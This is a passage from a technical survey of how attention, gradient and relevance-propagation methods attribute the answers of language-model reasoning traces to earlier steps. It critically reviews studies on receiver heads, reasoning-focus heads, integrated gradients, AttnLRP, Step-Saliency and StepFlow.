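Averaging over all heads mixes attention used for reasoning with attention that serves other functions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence from a series of letters, therefore keeps only the small set of heads that attend most to the letters. It selects those heads on one set of conversations and evaluates them on another, because among 1,920 heads a few will show almost any pattern by chance.

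*ATTNPO* (2026), a training method for more efficient reasoning, selects attention heads using labelled pairs of one essential and one redundant step from the same trace. It counts how often each head gives the essential step the higher score while the model writes its final solution. Some heads in the middle-to-late layers did this well, and combining several heads added little. The researchers also deleted 30% of the steps from traces with correct answers to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting the lowest-scoring steps made little difference.

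*ThoughtFold* compared scores from the first, middle and last layers and from the average of all layers. Its pruning was fairly robust to the choice, so it did not need such careful selection. Pruning is easier than diagnosis, though, because it only requires separating useful steps from padding. *ThoughtFold* presents attention as a practical proxy and does not assume that it explains every dependency.

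An analyst with one failed trace has only its raw scores, which are also less reliable than averages over many traces. *Reasoning Denoiser* reports that these scores vary with the length and structure of the trace, and that using them to discard steps consistently worked worse than using a projection learned from many examples.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few sentences throughout a trace. For each head, they averaged every column of the sentence matrix, counting only later sentences at least four sentences away:

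v(i) = mean of M(j, i) over all *j* ≥ *i* + 4

The gap keeps attention between neighbouring sentences from dominating the score. It also means the score can't be computed for short traces such as the tank example, which has no two sentences that far apart.

Each head now has one value per sentence, and the kurtosis of those values measures how much they are concentrated in a few peaks:

kurtosis = mean of [(v(i) − mean of v) / standard deviation of v]⁴

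Because of the fourth power, extreme values dominate the kurtosis. If one sentence out of 20 has a value of 0.11 and the other 19 have 0.01, the kurtosis is about 18. If ten sentences have 0.11 and ten have 0.01, it is exactly 1. The researchers averaged each head's kurtosis over 20 traces from the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and called the heads with the highest averages receiver heads. A sentence's receiver score is its average v(i) over the top 16 heads.

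High kurtosis shows that a head concentrates its attention on certain sentences, but not that those sentences matter. The researchers therefore checked whether the pattern was consistent across problems and heads. Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated at *r* = .67 with scores from the other half, so largely the same heads have high kurtosis on different problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of .60 between pairs of heads. However, randomly chosen heads correlated at .45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

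Some of this shared preference may come from position. Later in a trace, attention is split among more prominent sentences. At sentence 20 there might be two, each receiving half of the weight, and at sentence 100 there might be ten, each receiving a tenth. This lowers the scores of late sentences. Attention also tends to be stronger between nearby sentences, which raises the scores of late sentences because everything that follows them is close. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position invalidates their results, but they corrected for it only with the four-sentence gap. Comparing a sentence with others in the same part of the trace is therefore safer than comparing it with one 80 sentences earlier.

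Sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work receive the most attention from receiver heads, and sentences that compute receive little. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same ordering, although the researchers used its top 64 heads because these made the differences clearer. This limits the method's use for finding arithmetic mistakes, because a computation such as "3 × 8 = 26" would probably get a low score even if the whole answer depended on it.

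One trace from Bogdan and Macar's work contains an error that the model later corrects. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. In sentence 8, it multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. It then converts the number to decimal and gets 19, which is correct because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In their summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar give sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples that receive high attention. In sentences 42 and 64, the model recalls its earlier answer of 20 and notices the conflict. The examples do not include sentence 8, where the model first gets 20, or sentence 3, where it proposes the multiplication. *Reasoning Denoiser* describes a similar tendency in repetitive traces, where attention concentrates on the later occurrence of a repeated step. High attention may therefore mark where the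 model discussed an error rather than where it made one.

### Does training for reasoning create receiver heads?

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that models learn this narrow attention when they are trained to reason. They ran the same traces through the base version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared its top 16 heads with those of the reasoning model. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. The researchers found no difference when they made the same comparison with the Llama model, and they call their conclusion somewhat tenuous.

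A later result agrees with the Llama comparison. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) used receiver heads to choose which sentences to delete from published traces, so that other developers would learn less by training on them. They had a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 128 traces for each of two datasets, then scored the sentences with that model's receiver heads and with those of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not yet been trained on the traces. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of .70 on mathematics problems and .67 on MMLU, where 1 means identical order. The correlations rose to .78 and .71 after the Llama model was trained on the traces.

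Most of the agreement therefore existed before the training. Either ordinary language models already pick out such sentences from the text, or both models respond to position in the same way. The agreement is also weaker at the top of the ranking, which is the part an analyst would use. On the mathematics problems, the two models' lists of the five highest-scoring sentences shared only two or three sentences on average before training, and about three afterwards.

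An ablation experiment gives better evidence that receiver heads do something useful. Bogdan and colleagues chose 32 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, disabled some of the heads in the 14-billion-parameter model and ran it 16 times on each problem. For comparison, they disabled equally many other heads in the same layers. Accuracy was 64.1% with all heads intact:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
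|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256, the confidence intervals of the two conditions overlap almost completely. With 512, the difference of about ten points is statistically significant (*p* = .02), although in some late layers so many heads counted as receiver heads that the two groups partly overlapped. The experiment suggests that receiver heads contribute more to accuracy than other heads, but the difference appears only when more than a quarter of all heads are disabled. It does not test whether the sentences that receiver heads attend to most determine the answer. Sentences with high receiver scores tend to have larger effects in the resampling experiments, but the correlation is weak.

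### Reasoning-focus heads

Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of the answer, rather than those of the whole trace, place on each part of the text. They used 100 samples per model from each of two datasets, MATH-500 and WildBench (a collection of real user requests). The answer tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than to earlier answer tokens. They attended relatively little to the question, possibly because it is short and far away. In the tank problem, the 40 litres could matter even if the answer attended little to the question, because S3 repeats the number.

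The researchers then ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the answer to the reasoning trace and called the top ones reasoning-focus heads. Most are in the middle layers (8 to 16 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 14 to 22 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 to 20 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model). Eight of the top ten on MATH-500 were also in the top ten on WildBench. Reasoning-focus heads hardly overlap with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, or with retrieval heads, which fetch facts from a long text.

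For each model, Zhang and colleagues plotted one such head on three problems. In most plots, the head's attention starts at the beginning of the trace and moves forward as the model writes its answer, forming a diagonal line. These lines often end near "wait" or "alternatively", typically where the model finishes one solution and starts to reconsider it. Some plots contain several parallel lines, which the researchers interpret as alternative solutions or checks that the model combines in its answer. Other lines continue past a "wait" because the model was only re-examining a step in the middle of a solution.

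A model that rewrites its solution in order would produce these diagonals, so the plots are reasonable evidence that these models draw the answer from the trace. The plots are less useful for diagnosing an error in the trace, because copying a wrong solution produces the same diagonal as copying a right one. To diagnose such an error, the analyst has to look at attention between steps within the trace.

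### The missing constant

Zhang and colleagues did this for one failed trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The problem was to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and give the result in the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model answered 6r² − 4r. Its trace contains the statement "C is 0", which nothing in the surrounding text justifies.

To find the source of this statement, Zhang and colleagues looked at the attention from its tokens to the preceding text. The average over all heads revealed little, since most of the weight fell on nearby words. But head 2 in layer 16, one of the reasoning-focus heads, attended strongly to an earlier remark, "But 0r³ is just 0, so we can ignore that." It gave this remark about five times as much weight as the average over all heads. The average over the top ten reasoning-focus heads also linked the two passages,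 so the finding doesn't depend on a single head. They conclude that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant. Head 2 also attended to the correct "−24" earlier in the trace, which suggests to them that the model had the right number available and a later part of the network mishandled it.

The selected heads clearly show more than the average over all heads, but the printed trace suggests that the error began one sentence earlier than the head indicated. The model expanded both products correctly and wrote the −24 in the combined expression. It then collected the r³, r and r² terms one by one and summed up the result as 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, leaving out the −24. The head pointed to the next sentence, the remark about 0r³. When the model later matched its result to Ar² + Br + C, "C is 0" was the correct reading of the expression it had written.

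Restoring "−24" to the summary line, leaving the remark about 0r³ in place and letting the model continue would test the two accounts. If the model then writes that C is −24, the missing term caused the error. If it still writes that C is 0, the explanation by Zhang and colleagues becomes more likely. They did not report this test. They intervened on a separate set of artificial comparison questions, using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. So far, the case shows that selected heads can help an analyst find the right part of a trace.

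### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued about such inferences before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of highlighting words with high attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying medical records and answering questions.

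They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient (Kendall's τ) averaged .37, which means they put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, the correlation was only about .1. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

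Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced practically the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, one can't say the model made that prediction because it attended to particular words. The main exception was recognising records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed the output.

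Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the inference from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, and an actual model might not produce them. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

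They backed this up with experiments. When they retrained the models with equal attention on every word, performance on the two news tasks barely fell (from an F1 score of .964 to .960 on one of them), so little could be learned about attention from those tasks. They also managed to train whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, but the attention weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

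In their most informative test, they passed the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 score of .753 with the original weights, .699 when it learned its own and .503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. The altered weights did worse on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

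Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who expects attention to give the single true explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to measure faithfully how much each input token mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

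Only part of this applies to long traces. In the recurrent models, attention was sometimes dispensable because the network had already passed information between words before the attention layer. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention, so its attention as a whole can't be dispensable in this way. Individual heads can be, however, since removing 128 of them in the ablation experiment did not significantly reduce accuracy. A striking map from one head may therefore show something the model did not need.

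The problem of mixed information applies to transformers at least as much. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading because the vector at each word already contained information from other words. In models that encoded each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from .37 to about .65. By layer 16 of a transformer, information from earlier positions can have been mixed into each position's vector many times. In the case of the missing constant, the head that attended to the remark about 0r³ may have been retrieving information that came from the faulty line before it.

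Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence also gives less support to diagnosis than to other uses of attention. An analyst can use high attention weights to list steps that may have caused a wrong answer, without ruling out others. But to say that a particular step did cause it, the analyst needs a faithful explanation, and both sides of the dispute agree that attention alone is not enough for that.

### Corrections for content and depth

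A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the content of that position, so even a large weight contributes little if the vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead:

contribution of *u* to *t* = A(t, u) × ‖vector that the head computes from position *u*‖

They applied this to BERT, an earlier language model, and found that the special tokens that attracted the most attention often had very short vectors. With invented lengths, the correction changes the tank example as follows:

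| Part of the text | Weight | Vector length | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Question | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| S2 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.28 | 30% |
| S3 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 60% |

The sink nearly disappears without any special rule, and S2 now clearly stands out from the question, though S3 still ranks first. The correction measures the length of each vector but not its direction, so it can't show whether S2 pushed the model towards 14 or away from it, and two long vectors may cancel each other. Another correction multiplies attention by gradients to account for how sensitive the output is to each weight. The receiver scores and the maps of reasoning-focus heads use plain attention weights.

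Neither the weights nor the vector lengths of one layer show where the information at a position came from. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows it down through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I (because each position also keeps its own vector from one layer to the next) and multiplies the layers together:

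R = Ã(last layer) × … × Ã(first layer), where Ã = ½A + ½I

In an example model with two layers, the answer attends to S3 with weight 0.8, to S2 with 0.1 and to the question with 0.1 in each layer. S3 attends to S2 with weight 0.7 and to the question with 0.3, and S2 attends only to the question. Of the weight that does not stay at the answer's own position, rollout assigns 0.53 to S3, 0.25 to S2 and 0.21 to the question. S2's share rises from 0.1 to 0.25 because some of the information the answer receives from S3 originally came from S2.

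Rollout inherits the faults of averaging over heads and ignores everything in the network except attention. It also covers only a single forward pass, so it credits S2 for the information the network carried from S2 to later positions, but not for leading the model to write "14" in S3.

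## Scoring earlier steps with gradients

Attention weights show where a model could have drawn information from, but not how the answer would change if that information were different. Gradients measure this effect, at least for small changes. Training software already computes gradients, so one forward and one backward pass can score every token of the question and the trace for its effect on a single target. The simplest scores have well-known faults, and the methods that correct them introduce new ones.

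### Gradient times input

In a linear model, each input contributes its value times its coefficient. In a neural network, the gradient can stand in for the coefficient. A token's embedding has many entries, so the token's score is a sum over them:

score of a token = Σ x_d × ∂F/∂x_d, summed over all entries *d* of its embedding

F is the target, for example the log probability of "14" or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Unlike the size of a gradient, this score has a sign. A positive score for "26" suggests that the token supports the answer 14, and a negative score suggests that the token counts against that answer.

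Positive and negative scores can cancel when an analyst adds up the tokens of a step. Suppose "26" scores +0.4 and "3 × 8" scores −0.4, because the correct product makes 16 more likely. S2 then totals zero, although both parts matter. Taking absolute values before adding prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of each token's effect.

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied scores of this kind before reasoning models existed. They compared prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. They mainly used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and took 50 questions from each of four datasets. They marked the question tokens that a person would consider relevant, such as the numbers in a word problem, and computed scores for them with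 respect to the final answer token.

Chain-of-thought prompts lowered these scores on all four datasets and with all four scoring methods, although Wu and colleagues had expected an increase. They suspect that the longer prompt and the written reasoning spread the influence over more tokens. The scores did become more stable. When the researchers reworded the questions in two of the datasets, the scores of relevant tokens changed a great deal with ordinary prompts but little with chain-of-thought prompts. Chain-of-thought scores also varied less when the model answered the same question 20 times.

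Some of this stability may come from the scores being smaller, since smaller scores vary less in absolute terms even if their relative variation is unchanged. The experiment also can't explain why chain of thought helps, because chain of thought improved GPT-J's accuracy only on film reviews (from 50% to 64%). Wu and colleagues add that different gradient methods produced very different values.

Two of their four methods were contrastive, meaning they score what made the model choose one token over another. For the tank, the target would be the logit of "14" minus the logit of "16". Anything that favours both numbers equally, such as the word "Answer", cancels out. This suits an analyst who knows the right answer and wants to find what favoured the wrong one.

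### Saturation and noise

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls gradient times input a reasonable starting point, but shows that it can miss an input that matters. Its example is the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

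Saturation is likely in traces because the model is often nearly certain of its answer before writing it. The gradient of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. This factor shrinks all the scores for one answer equally, so it doesn't change their ranking but makes scores for different targets hard to compare. Using the logit as the target removes this factor, but not the flat regions deeper in the network.

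Gradients can also be noisy. In a deep network, the gradient can change erratically between almost identical inputs, so its value at one input may be a poor guide to its values nearby. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that gradient times input is fast but noisy and matches the behaviour of large transformers poorly.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *b*, an input that should carry no information, to the actual input *x*:

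IG(x_d) = (x_d − b_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_d dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

Completeness also lets the analyst check the calculation. In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points, each needing its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

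The baseline determines what the scores explain. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that this baseline is not valid text. The points along the path are not text either, so the average includes the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

Gradients are unnecessary if the baseline is the corrected trace, with 24 in place of 26 and everything else the same, and each number is a single token. Every token except "26" then has x − b = 0 and scores zero, so by completeness "26" receives the whole difference between the two runs. That difference is the direct effect of S2, which can be measured with two forward passes.

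Integrated gradients also divide credit between inputs that work together. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the entire output to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all orders of switching the inputs on, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

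### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a linear layer, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

where wⱼᵢxᵢ is what input *i* contributes to unit *j*, zⱼ is the unit's total and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. A function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged, so a flat region does not erase it as it erases a gradient.

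Attention needs additional rules, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers also left out the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, covers the whole network. Where a head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores zᵢ into weights aᵢ that sum to one:

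R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × Σⱼ R(aⱼ)]

The softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default as a hidden constant that absorbs some of the relevance. Their method needs little more computation than one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens of passes. In their tests on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and image models, it was more faithful than the alternatives, including integrated gradients. None of these language models is a reasoning model that writes long traces.

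You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, identified two weaknesses. One appears in the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, where the scores depend on which numbers the program multiplies first:

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
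| LRP, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Setting one number to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In an ordinary transformer, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so You and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small attention model without softmax. A given model always multiplies in the same order, so its scores are reproducible. But part of the credit depends on how someone wrote the program rather than on what the network computes.

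The other weakness concerns the softmax rule. Using BERT on film reviews, You et al. skipped this rule and passed all the relevance through the value vectors. The resulting scores agreed better with the effect of removing single inputs, and most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers. However, the full AttnLRP rules do better on tests that delete or insert several of the highest-ranked inputs, and neither type of test has shown which version is better for long traces.

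### Choosing useful segments with integrated gradients

In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) used integrated gradients to decide which parts of a trace a model should learn from. They split traces at paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", so their segments are longer than single steps. They then used the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score every token, with the correct answer as the target, a padding token as the baseline and 50 points along the path. Scoring the traces for 817 mathematics questions took about 7 GPU-hours, almost as long as fine-tuning the same model on them.

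For a segment of *N* tokens, they calculated two values:

strength = Σ |IG(token)| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG(token)| / Σ |IG(token)|

Four tokens with scores of +2 each give a strength of 4 and a consistency of 1. Scores of +3, −1, +3 and −1 give the same strength but a consistency of 0.5. Wang and colleagues kept the strongest segments, which together made up 70% of the total strength, then dropped those with a consistency above 0.8. They interpret one-sided scores as a sign of shallow or skewed reasoning and mixed scores as a sign of reflection. About 33% of segments, containing 45% of the tokens, passed both filters.

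They preferred integrated gradients to removing segments because removal can underrate early groundwork. If a later segment repeats an earlier one's content, deleting the earlier one changes little. Integrated gradients can attribute the answer to both segments because the method moves all the embeddings towards the baseline together. For example, when S3's embeddings are too close to the baseline to supply the 14, changes to S2 may still affect the answer.

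Wang and colleagues say that the method therefore captures both direct and indirect influence. It does capture the influence of information that passes through the network's layers. Like attention rollout, however, it doesn't capture the total effect, because the text of S3 stays fixed during the calculation.

They tested the selection by fine-tuning models on complete traces while counting only the chosen segments in the training loss. The table gives results for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six benchmarks. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token.

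| Trained on | Accuracy, greedy (%) | Accuracy, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments that raise confidence in the answer | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Strong segments | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Strong segments with mixed signs | 46.9 | 51.7 |

The selected segments outperformed random ones by only 1.8 points with greedy decoding and 0.9 with sampling. The consistency filter made answers shorter without improving greedy accuracy. When Wang and colleagues split the traces at broader phrases, such as "But" and "Hmm", the average trace had 33.5 segments instead of 22.5. Greedy accuracy then rose from 46.9% to 51.5%, while sampled accuracy fell from 51.7% to 51.5%. Because the greedy results are so sensitive to segmentation, they are weak evidence for a particular scoring formula. Deleting the low-scoring segments from the training traces reduced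 accuracy to 43.9%, so those segments had some use.

The selection rule is poorly suited to finding errors because its consistency filter discards segments with uniformly negative scores. According to Wang and colleagues, such segments can push the reasoning towards a wrong conclusion, so someone diagnosing a failed trace would want to read them first.

### Step-Saliency

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, developed a method for reasoning traces that combines gradients with attention. Step-Saliency asks how sensitive the prediction of each token is to each attention weight. For a token *t*, an earlier token *k* and one layer, the score is

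I(t, k) = mean over heads of | A(t, k) × ∂Lₜ/∂A(t, k) |, where Lₜ = −log P(token *t* | earlier tokens)

Suppose that when the model writes the "14" in S3, a head puts a weight of 0.50 on a full stop and 0.10 on the "26" in S2. If the gradients are 0.1 and 1.0, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives scores of 0.05 and 0.10. The "26" now ranks higher because the prediction hardly depends on what the head takes from the full stop. The gradient captures whether a contribution points in a direction that affects the target, which a correction for vector length leaves out.

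The absolute value keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it hides whether attention to "26" made 14 more or less likely. Two heads with opposite effects both add to the score even if their net effect is zero. Xu and colleagues leave signed scores for future work.

They next divide each score by the total for its row:

s(t, k) = I(t, k) / [Σ I(t, k′) + ε], summed over all earlier tokens *k*′

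If no other token has a score, the full stop and "26" now get about 0.33 and 0.67. Scores a thousand times smaller would give the same result, so a token that the model predicted with near certainty counts as much as one whose prediction depended heavily on the context. Finally, they average these values over every pair of tokens from two steps to get a map of steps, as Bogdan and colleagues did with attention weights.

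The question is one segment, and the text after the trace, which Xu and colleagues call the summary, is another. Averaging reduces noise, but it can hide one decisive number in a long step, as it can with attention.

According to an appendix, the method runs a backward pass from each token's loss and keeps the gradients for one row of attention weights. A single pass from the summed losses wouldn't work, because a change in one row also affects the predictions of later tokens. A complete map of a 4,208-token trace therefore takes roughly 4,208 backward passes, while explaining only a two-token answer takes two.

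Anyone who reimplements the formula has to use the row of the position just before token *t*, as with plain attention weights, because the gradient for the row of position *t* is zero. The appendix doesn't mention this shift. Each score uses only one row, so it measures a single link. Tracing an answer back through S3 to S2 therefore means chaining the scores.

### Shallow lock-in and deep decay

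Xu and colleagues compared maps of correct and wrong traces for the same questions, using GPT-OSS-20B, the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and QwQ-32B-Preview. In the shallow layers (the first quarter of the network), correct traces kept a visible connection to the question and to several earlier steps. In wrong traces, the scores were concentrated on the current step and its neighbours, a pattern Xu and colleagues call shallow lock-in.

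In deeper layers, the trace's scores fell for both groups, but faster for wrong traces. The summary then depended mostly on itself and the last few steps, a pattern called deep decay. The two patterns are measured by averaging how strongly each trace step draws on itself and how strongly the summary draws on itself.

They say that these patterns reliably separate wrong traces from correct ones, but they don't report how many traces they compared or an error rate for classifying single traces. Trace length may also contribute to the patterns. Each row sums to one, so the average score per earlier token falls as a trace gets longer. Wang and colleagues found that wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones for the same question. This could explain some of the weak connection between summary and trace, but not shallow lock-in, where wrong traces have higher scores.

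### StepFlow, a repair based on the maps

Xu and colleagues then built StepFlow, which changes the network's activations while it generates text, without computing gradients during generation. One part, the Odds-Equal Bridge, works in the first quarter of the layers. It sets a minimum share of attention, at most 0.15, for the question while the model writes its trace, and for the trace while the model writes its summary. With a minimum of 0.15, if a head gives 0.05 to the question, 0.90 to the trace and 0.05 to other tokens, the bridge changes the first two shares to 0.15 and 0.80.

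The other part, Step Momentum Injection, works in the last quarter of the layers. At the start of each new step, it averages the value vectors of the previous step, multiplies the average by 0.06 and adds the result to the activations.

With StepFlow, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 54.9% to 66.7%, or about three and a half more correct answers out of 30. On the 2024 examination, its accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. All the models in the study improved on all six benchmarks, usually by less than on AIME 2025.

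In an ablation, Xu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort:

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without StepFlow | 62.0 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Bridge only | 64.5 | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| Injection only | 64.0 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| Both | 69.2 | 70.3 | 79.5 |

On AIME 2025, StepFlow's two parts together gained 7.2 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. The reported 95% confidence intervals are 58.0 to 66.0 without StepFlow and 65.2 to 73.2 with it. The scores with either part alone fall within the first interval. Each interval is about as wide as expected if all 480 runs (16 for each problem) were independent. Runs on the same problem are not independent, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

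StepFlow increases computation by about a third, so Xu and colleagues also compared it with other ways to spend extra computation. Accuracy here is the average over the 2024 and 2025 examinations, and voting means taking the most common of several answers:

| Method, distilled 32-billion-parameter model | Computation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1.0× | 63.8 |
| Longer traces | 1.35× | 65.0 |
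| StepFlow | 1.35× | 70.6 |
| Voting over 2 answers | 2.0× | 66.5 |
| Voting over 4 answers | 4.0× | 68.5 |
| Voting over 8 answers | 8.0× | 70.2 |

StepFlow's advantage was smaller on GPT-OSS-20B, where voting over four answers scored slightly higher (67.8% against 67.6%). Still, the gains are hard to attribute to extra computation alone.

It is less certain that StepFlow works by repairing the two patterns. Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved". They point out that StepFlow works best when it changes only the first and last quarters of the layers. But they compared this only with wider bands that included those same layers, and did not try the middle layers alone.

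They also classified the AIME problems that StepFlow turned from wrong to right. In 72% of them, the model had lost an intermediate result or a premise, while conceptual errors made up 10% to 14%. These percentages don't show how common each kind of error was before StepFlow, so they can't establish that StepFlow fixes one kind at a higher rate.

A test with misplaced step boundaries gives better evidence that the step structure matters. On GPQA-Diamond, random boundaries reduced StepFlow's gain from 5.1 to 1.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and from 5.2 to 1.4 points for QwQ-32B-Preview. Xu and colleagues treat the test as evidence of robustness and say accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points, but their figures include a drop of 3.8.

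One AIME problem shows why the mechanism is uncertain. The model correctly derived the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ, then dropped the second when it combined them and answered 593. With StepFlow, it combined them into −432 sin θ and reached the correct answer, 540. Xu and colleagues credit the bridge with keeping the earlier derivation visible. But they also say that the bridge moves attention from the trace to the question while the model is writing its trace, and the dropped term was in the trace. The injection may have helped, or the second run may have gone better by chance.

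On another AIME problem, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step and built the next three steps on the resulting false constraint. StepFlow preserved the mistake because each later step already drew properly on the one before it. The tank trace has the same structure. S3 uses the 26 from S2 as it should, so a Step-Saliency map could look normal even though the answer is wrong.

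## Following influence through intermediate steps to the question

Most attention and gradient scores measure a single link, so scoring only the answer to the tank problem mostly shows the influence of S3. S3 then gets credit that belongs partly to S2 and the question.

Pan, Liu and colleagues measured this loss in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task, finding several items in a long text, and had it answer once directly and once after a chain of thought. It was right both times. They then explained the answers with AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers. The prompt received 19% of the credit for the direct answers but only 7% for those that followed a chain of thought. The ranking of tokens within the prompt also got worse. With the model's own text left out of the ranking, the share of key prompt tokens in the top 10%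 fell from 26% to 9%.

The problem may be worse in failed traces. If they show the deep decay that Xu and colleagues described, a single round of attribution would stop early in the traces an analyst wants to follow further back.

### Adding up the paths

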